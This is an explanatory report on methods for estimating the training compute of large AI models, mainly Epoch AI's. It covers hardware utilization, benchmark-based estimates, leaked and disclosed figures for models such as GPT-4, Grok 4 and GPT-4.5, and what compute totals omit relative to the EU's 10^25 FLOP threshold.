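| 608 jobs at one Nvidia research group | 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% on average |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 18% on average |

The figures for Megatron-LM, PaLM and the Llama models come from a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, so they are second-hand. The MegaScale figure is from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the 2022 test is from *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*.

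Pedersen and colleagues collected the 608 jobs over two weeks in August and September 2025. They consider 35% to 50% utilization healthy, but the average was 25%, and the largest jobs, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged only 14%. Many of these were probably experiments rather than final runs, and Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to have lower utilization. But the sample also includes ordinary jobs that nobody would have written a paper about. Developers have more reason to publish a good utilization figure than a bad one, so published figures may be too high.

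Beam is harder to discount, because it is a finished model from a well-documented run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives a pretraining MFU of 21% when the run was steady and 18% averaged over all steps. In two later stages with longer texts, the median MFU was 13.7% and then 7.7%, though part of the drop may be because Reflection's formula leaves out attention.

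Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. The chips training such a model have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, which then do relatively little arithmetic on it. The GB300's peak speed is also about seven times the A100's, so any wait for data wastes more potential arithmetic. Both factors probably lowered utilization, and both apply to many other recent models.

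An Epoch AI analysis found that utilization had risen by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. That trend is based on only 22 models, and given the newer figures, it would be unwise to extend it to large mixture-of-experts models.

### Choosing the right peak speed

Nvidia often advertises a chip's speed for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. This doubles the quoted figure. According to Epoch's tutorial, the sparse speed is relevant only to running finished models, so an estimate of training compute should use the lower, "dense" speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides a total for 72 GPUs by 72, then by two to convert from sparse to dense, which gives a dense peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. Without the second division, the compute estimate would be twice as high.

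The number format can cause an error of the same size. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,978 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Llama 4's 39% utilization is relative to the BF16 peak. The same speed would be about 20% of the FP8 peak. An estimator can use either peak with its matching percentage, but combining the 39% with the FP8 peak would double the result.

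Combining the FP8 peak with a default utilization such as 40% is also risky, because a faster format doesn't necessarily make training much faster. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats and sometimes switched to BF16 alone. Training speed stayed about the same when the run switched to BF16, and utilization rose only because the peak speed in the denominator was lower.

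For mixed formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate a combined peak from the time that each share of the work would take at full speed. An H100 that did half of its operations in BF16 and half in FP8 would have a combined peak of about 1,319 trillion operations per second. Other researchers divide by the BF16 peak whatever the format, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does. For 4-bit training, this can validly give a utilization above 100%, but that figure can't be combined with the 4-bit peak to estimate compute.

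Chips may be unable to reach even the correct peak. The H100's peak is calculated for tensor cores running at 1,830 MHz. During a long multiplication of large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit power and heat. At that clock speed, utilization couldn't exceed 74% even if the tensor cores never paused. The gap between advertised and actual speed varies between chips. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that Nvidia's L40S reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a large matrix multiplication, while the cheaper 5060 Ti reached 108%. A utilization figure from one type of chip is therefore only a rough guide to utilization on another.

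### Idle time and shared GPU-hours

Training on thousands of chips stops often, and the number of days from start to finish includes these interruptions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Recovery was mostly automatic, so useful training took up more than 90% of the time. With ByteDance's ByteRobust system, that share was 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

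Beam's pretraining was less smooth. It lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that Reflection kept in the final model. The rest included 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, 103 recoveries, and work that Reflection had to discard because it came after the last saved copy of the model. After a restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal utilization, but the 18% average already includes this slowdown.

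With Reflection's figure for peak speed, the hardware method gives:

6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

With Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, 6ND gives:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The two agree to within about 9%, as they did for Llama 2 70B. But an outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed a utilization of 30% to 50%, would have estimated between 7.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. That is 2.3 to 3.9 times the 6ND figure, and the upper end is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. To match the 6ND figure, the outsider would have had to assume a utilization of about 13% for the whole period, which hardly anyone would have chosen based on the published record.

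Reported GPU-hours can also cover more than one model. *Llama 2* gives a total of 3.3 million for the family, of which only about half went into the 70B model. An estimator who used the total for that model alone would get 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^23. Meta's paper lists the hours for each model, but if a developer published only the total, outsiders would have to guess the split. If the total also included experiments, which have lower utilization, the right utilization rate would be even harder to choose.

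### Why Epoch counts operations first

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can because utilization is uncertain. For an ordinary transformer, 6ND is usually within about 10% of the true compute, whereas a utilization range of 30% to 50% spans a factor of 1.7, and the true utilization for a model like Beam lies outside that range. If the developer reports an MFU, the hardware method usually adds little information about the number of operations, since the developer already counted them to calculate the MFU.

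The tutorial recommends using both methods where possible, as a check. Epoch did this for a few models around 2022, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. This supports the estimates for models of that period, but the comparison predates most of the large mixture-of-experts models for which the usual utilization range now looks doubtful.

The hardware method is still useful when the number of tokens is secret, as it is for GPT-4 and many later models, or when the architecture is too unusual for 6ND. It can also give an upper limit without any assumption about actual utilization. At 100% utilization, the chips that trained Llama 2 70B would have performed 1.9 × 10^24 operations, so if Meta's GPU-hours are right, its pretraining must have used well under 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation for Beam's pretraining gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the actual compute could have been above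 or below 10^25.

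## Estimates when developers disclose almost nothing

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no model size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety in a passage that *GPT 4* quotes. Without such details, 6ND and the hardware method lack the inputs they need. Epoch AI can still compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows, or infer the chips and running time from leaks, press reports and executives' remarks. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, seven had compute estimates based on test scores alone, and eight had no estimate.

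### Reading compute off benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and the relationship usually follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, and fits a sigmoid relating compute to score on each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across all the benchmarks as its estimate. If Epoch knows something about the developer's resources, it combines that information with the estimate.

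One simple form of the curve is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀ C − m)))

Here C is training compute, k is the steepness of the curve, and m is the value of log₁₀ C at which a model scores 50%. Solving for compute gives:

log₁₀ C = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Benchmark | Compute for a score of 50% | k | Unknown model's score | Implied compute (FLOP) |
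|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| B | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 60% | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| C | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.0 | 90% | 7.9 × 10^24 |

For benchmark A, m is 24.5, so log₁₀ C is 24.5 + ln(3) ÷ 1.5, or about 25.23. The median of the three results is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A benchmark is poor evidence when the model's score is close to the maximum. On C, a score of 94% instead of 90% would nearly double the implied compute, to 1.5 × 10^25, because the curve is flat there. Four extra points on B would raise B's implied compute by only 39%. Taking the median helps, since the higher score on C would leave the final estimate unchanged.

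To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves again without them, and estimated their compute from their scores:

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
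| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. However, the method estimated that Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B each used more than 10^25 FLOP, when both used less.

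The test probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Epoch could test it only by leaving out models whose compute it knew. Most of those have public weights, but Epoch needs the method for closed models from a few leading companies, which may get better performance from the same amount of compute. The largest model in the test used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch's benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is outside the tested range.

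### Models that are more efficient than the reference models

The method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the reference models do. If the developer of the invented model had found methods that reach the same scores with a sixth of the compute, it would have used about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate would still be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the actual compute, because the scores would be the same. For a model less efficient than the reference models, the estimate would be too low.

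Newer models are usually more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. It measures how that number rises with compute within three families of Llama models, where the training methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement among frontier models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because the measured effect of compute differs between the Llama families.

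At sixfold a year, the estimate for a model released five months after the reference models would be about twice the true value, an error as large as the average in Epoch's test. For a model released a year after them, the estimate would be six times the true value.

Epoch tried to limit this drift when it estimated the leading models of 2024 by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But it thought the models it was estimating were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so its figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, are more likely to be too high than too low. Epoch declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others, but used it for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month.

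Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, adds to the problem because the small model scores better than its own training compute would suggest. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis for this reason. A developer that keeps its training data secret may not mention distillation, and outsiders then can't tell which models to exclude.

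Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct answers, probably distorts the estimates more. Since late 2024, companies have used it to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that this training can cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold, though the figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The training took little compute at first. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, which raises their scores without adding to training compute.

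OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how far off the method could be. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. If compute alone explained the difference, at the average rate for the Llama families (0.168 in their equation), GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

Epoch believes that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. It doesn't apply the benchmark method to reasoning models.

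Epoch AI also advises researchers to exclude benchmark-based compute estimates from any study of how scores depend on compute. Models with these estimates would lie close to the fitted curve because Epoch used the curve to estimate their compute, so the relationship would look tighter than it is. The estimates would also hide progress in training methods. A model six times as efficient as the others would get a compute estimate six times too high, so its efficiency would look ordinary.

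Researchers can filter out these entries by their estimation method, but the filter may miss indirect cases, such as Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4, as the larger model, had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The database figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from benchmark scores.

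### GPT-4

For GPT-4, Epoch had something better than scores. A description of the training run leaked in 2023, and a copy of it in *GPT-4 Tokens* gives about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization. With the midpoints of those ranges, the hardware method gives:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

*Compute-intensive models*, a public view of Epoch's database, lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Epoch labels the estimate Speculative and warns in the notes that it had much less information about GPT-4 than about most other systems.

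The leak's ranges would allow only 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch was right to use a wider interval, because the main doubt is whether the leak is accurate. The leak's stated total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP fits its other numbers but doesn't confirm them, because anyone who had those numbers could have calculated the total. To reach the top of Epoch's interval in 100 days, the 25,000 chips would have to run at 65% of their peak speed. A total that high would more likely mean that OpenAI used more chips or trained for longer than the leak suggests.

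According to the leak, utilization was low partly because failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The 32% to 36% figure therefore seems to include lost time, and an estimator who also subtracted days for interruptions would count that time twice.

Many outside claims about other models' compute rely on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection AI stated that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that amount for its previous model and the new one performed better. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 such runs a month. Using the two ends of Epoch's interval for GPT-4 would give a range of 11 to 59.

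### Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, depends mostly on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague.

Epoch starts with the previous model, Grok 3. xAI trained it on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, and Epoch used the training time to estimate 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI also said that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and that Grok 2 used more than GPT-4. Dividing 4.6 × 10^26 by 15 gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2. That is consistent with xAI's statement, since Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, but the check is fairly weak because GPT-4's true figure could be higher than 3.1 × 10^25.

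Epoch estimated Grok 4's training compute from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up the training. The result was 246 million H100-hours, equal to 100,000 chips running for 102 days. At the launch, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Converting that ratio into FLOP requires knowing how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used. If it was 1% of Grok 3's total, the Grok 4 figure would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while a 10% share would make it equal to all of Grok 3's training compute.

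Epoch's two figures for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed if training used BF16, or 29% if it used FP8. For a run of this size, 57% would be unusually high and 29% would be unremarkable. The compute estimate therefore depends a good deal on the number format as well as on the scale-up.

Epoch also estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It calculated both numbers from the H100-hours, so they aren't evidence for the compute figure.

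### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI had more evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about the number of operations used to train it, so in a study of OpenAI's spending it estimated the cost directly from chip-hours. Epoch believed that OpenAI had used a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It used satellite images and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and Epoch estimated that it lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

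Converting these inputs to FLOP takes only the H100's BF16 peak and an assumed utilization, here 40%:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Both results are well above the 6.4 × 10^25 that Epoch got from benchmark scores. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, the two methods would agree only if utilization were 21%. Reflection's Beam model had utilization about that low, so the lower figure is possible, but it requires three unfavourable assumptions at once. The benchmark-based estimate is probably too low here, although the method's usual error is to overestimate. That would make sense if GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the reference models did.

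Epoch AI gave no number for GPT-5's training compute, arguing only that it was probably less than GPT-4.5's. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New reasoning methods then made extra post-training very effective, so OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. In Epoch's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training might match results that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

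This shows only that OpenAI could have used less compute. To argue that it did, Epoch relied on the company's circumstances. Applying the new post-training to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. The argument is plausible, but most of it concerns incentives, and outsiders can't test it without knowing GPT-5's size or how long it was trained.

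### What spending can reveal

Epoch can also estimate compute from what a model cost to train. It estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large from a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comments from Anthropic suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch converted to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

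An estimator has to know what a reported cost covers. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, where the hardware portion is only the value the chips lost during the run. Buying the same hardware would have cost $800 million. According to the leak, renting the chips at about $1 an hour each would have cost $63 million. Someone who mistook the purchase price for the rental cost would overestimate the compute more than tenfold.

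A company's total spending is much less informative. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. Given Epoch's ranges for chips, training time and rental price, GPT-4.5's final training run could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the total. A bigger budget doesn't necessarily mean a bigger final run either. OpenAI's spending on research and training was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, which Epoch thinks used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

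Epoch now has better evidence about how many chips each company uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the electrical capacity of the company's data centers, which OpenAI disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch calculated that this was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, using the power needs of Nvidia's chips and a guess at the mix of chip models. It got a broadly similar number from reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year.

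This is a very loose upper limit on one training run, though. If OpenAI had used all of that capacity for 100 days at 40% utilization, it would have performed about 5.8 × 10^27 operations, more than ten times the estimate for Grok 4. In practice, companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combine research and development with inference (running finished models), so they don't show how much compute went into any one model.

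### When Epoch gives no figure

Epoch AI is sometimes fairly sure that a model used a very large amount of training compute but declines to give a figure. The eight models without a figure in its 2025 list were OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch placed o1 and o3 above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for such a run. For GPT-4.1, Epoch relied on the model's performance, which it considered better than GPT-4.5's, and on OpenAI's growing supply of hardware. This argument is shaky because GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5, and Epoch later concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less compute.

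Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 generate video, for which there were no standard benchmarks. Epoch compared these models with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. People preferred the results from Sora and Veo 2, and both developers had ample compute, so Epoch judged that these models had probably used more. User preferences can support a guess about whether a model is above or below a threshold, but hardly a specific number. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for Sora Turbo.

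Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they were above it. Epoch records these judgements separately from the compute figure in its database. A copy on DataHub from March 2026 has one field for models that Epoch estimates are over 10^25 FLOP and another for those that may be, as well as lower and upper bounds. Counting large models by the compute field alone therefore misses some that Epoch believes are over the threshold, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

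## What the totals include and leave out

Epoch AI's training compute estimate for a model covers all the training behind the released version, including the training of any earlier model the developer started from. It leaves out preparatory work, such as experiments and generating data with other models. These omissions were small when pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, took nearly all the compute, but they can now be larger than the errors in counting the compute that is included.

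### Base models and fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained model, called the base model, by training it further on narrower data. Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in the new model's total. Otherwise, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 70B in an afternoon would appear to have needed almost no compute.

Epoch is less clear about whether the total includes the fine-tuning itself. Its guide to the fields defines the total as "pretrain + finetune", but its estimation page puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The most natural reading is that the separate column shows one part of the total, though the March 2026 copy of the data on DataHub casts some doubt on this. Its file of frontier models has one column for training compute, another for the base model's compute, and a third for base and fine-tuning compute together. The third column would be redundant if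 the first always contained the same sum.

The entry for Llama 2 70B doesn't show whether Epoch's totals normally include fine-tuning, because Meta released both a pretrained model and Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for dialogue, and the entry could refer to either. Both calculations in the notes field cover only pretraining, and the fine-tuning field is blank. That is correct for the pretrained model, but it makes the total slightly too low for Llama 2-Chat, probably by about 1%, given the usual ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at the time.

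For most fine-tuned models, readers can't check the split because the fine-tuning compute field is empty. Epoch's guide lists a base model for 709 entries but fine-tuning compute for only 260, so at least 63% of the entries with a base model have no fine-tuning figure. The gap has grown since March 2026, when the counts were 672 and 259 according to *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student's analysis of the raw data. Over about eight months, the database gained 37 entries with a base model and one with a fine-tuning figure.

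A newer column for post-training compute, which would cover reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, is filled in even less often. Malik found a value for one model out of 3,237. Epoch's guide to the fields, which dates from November, doesn't mention the column. The boundary between the two columns isn't firm, because Epoch mostly goes by whether the developer describes a stage as fine-tuning, so two developers could do the same training and have different columns filled in.

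A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, so adding up the totals for related models can count the same compute more than once. Suppose a company trains a base model with 10^24 FLOP and releases three fine-tuned versions, each of which takes another 10^22. The four totals add up to 4.03 × 10^24, but the company performed only 1.03 × 10^24 operations. Epoch also excludes a previously published base model from the training time, though not from the compute. Dividing compute by training time for one of these fine-tuned versions would therefore overstate the speed of its chips by a factor of about 100.

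### Reinforcement learning

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. More pretraining also reliably produced a more capable model, so pretraining compute alone was a good guide to both total training compute and capability. Reinforcement learning has since made pretraining a smaller share of the total and a less reliable guide to capability.

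Few developers publish the size of their post-training. These are Epoch's figures, with the share of the total worked out from them:

| Model or period | Post-training compared with pretraining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models until about September 2024 | about 1% | about 1% |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | probably under 10% | under 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | about 20% | about 17% |

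The R1-Zero figure covers only reinforcement learning. Over 8,000 steps of this training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. A total that excluded reinforcement learning would omit a sixth of the model's compute, but that sixth accounts for most of its mathematical ability, at least as measured by this test.

Epoch makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch argues that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. This comparison is weaker because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because some of the gain comes from o1's longer answers rather than from its training.

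The article also reports that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning would go from 10% of pretraining compute to matching it in three and a half to seven months. The trend can't have continued for long after that, because each further tenfold increase would have required nearly ten times as many chips for the whole run. This growth still gives good reason to expect a much larger share in 2026 than in 2024, but it isn't enough to estimate that share.

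Developers' own totals can be ambiguous about what they include. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Readers couldn't tell whether that included reinforcement learning until the company clarified on Twitter that it did, according to the forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Even with the clarification, a model at the limit could have used 99% of its compute for pretraining or only half.

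Epoch adds pretraining and post-training compute together without weighting them, so its totals include reinforcement learning in principle, but reinforcement learning is harder to count than pretraining. The model generates answers, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, then learns from them, which takes about 6. Applying the 6ND rule to the answers would miss a quarter of the compute, and more if the developer threw some of the answers away. Epoch's estimation page has no formula for this.

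The hardware method can instead overestimate compute, because chips are less busy when a model generates text during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though an appendix gives 1% to 10% for the latter. A model like R1-Zero uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If utilization were 25% in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would take half as much chip-time as pretraining. Applying the pretraining rate to all the chip-hours would then give a total 25% too high.

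### Data, teachers and reward models

Epoch AI's total excludes the compute that other models use to help train the released one. The best-documented case is synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, so 25% is a poor estimate for models in general.

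The boundary of synthetic data is also unclear. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments for post-training, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. Other developers use models to rate existing text, filter it, or add worked steps to mathematics problems. All of these uses take compute and improve the result, but only some produce text that anyone would call training data.

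Distillation can involve much larger amounts of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its "teacher", the larger model, with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Producing such a "student" model takes three computations: its own training, the teacher's forward passes over the student's data, and the teacher's original training.

Suppose the student has 10 billion parameters, the teacher has 100 billion, and the developer trained each on 10 trillion tokens:

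Student's training: 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Teacher's forward passes: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Teacher's training: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch's rule gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the forward passes makes the total more than four times as large, and adding the teacher's training makes it 14 times as large.

Epoch counts all of a base model's compute toward a new model built from its weights, but counts none of it toward a model distilled from the same base. Both new models benefit from the earlier training. There is still a practical case for the distinction, because a base model is part of the new one and developers normally name it, while a teacher model may serve many students and may belong to another company. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million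 exchanges. Claude's answers were computed on chips that Anthropic was paying for, so MiniMax may not know how many operations they took.

In the DataHub copy of Epoch's data, the file of frontier models has fields for whether a developer used distillation or synthetic data and how much compute that took, but the file of all models lacks these fields.

Reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, are the least documented item. Training one can mean generating and grading millions of answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. There seems to be no published figure for how many FLOP such models use. Scoring alone can take substantial compute, because a reward model as large as the model in training adds about 2 operations per parameter for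 every token it reads, on top of the 8 for generating the answer and learning from it.

### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, abandons some runs and finishes others that it never releases. Epoch leaves all of this out of a model's total, and it is probably the largest omission. Epoch AI compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models:

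| Company | Period | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they filed before listing in Hong Kong, so they are more reliable than OpenAI's figure. The costs of the final runs are estimates for all three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be 12.2%, close to Z.ai's.

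These are shares of spending. The final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would still account for only about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

Excluding experiments is nonetheless the right choice for a database of models. One experiment may inform several later models or none, and any rule for dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary. But the exclusion makes the total a poor measure of the compute needed to develop a model for the first time. The total is closer to what a competitor would need if it already knew which methods worked. It also leaves out the extensive testing and data collection that post-training requires, which Epoch AI described for GPT-5. Models that owe more of their ability to post-training will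 therefore tend to have more of their compute missing.

A total may include failed work inside a successful run, depending on the estimation method. Operation counting leaves out steps that a developer discards after a crash, because it uses only the tokens that shaped the final model. The hardware method includes them unless the estimator has allowed for the lost time. Two entries can therefore differ in this respect even though Epoch applies the same rule to both.

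### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. Compared with pretraining, the developer uses a quarter as much compute to generate synthetic data beforehand, as with phi-4, and a fifth as much for reinforcement learning afterward, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

| Stage | FLOP | Epoch's rule | Rule that includes synthetic data |
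|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.5 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | counted | counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.9 × 10^24 | left out | counted |
| Total | | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^25 |

The two totals differ by 21% and fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though the inputs are known exactly. Both counting rules are defensible. The lower total is the compute another developer would need to train the model from the finished dataset, and the higher total also includes the compute needed to make the synthetic data.

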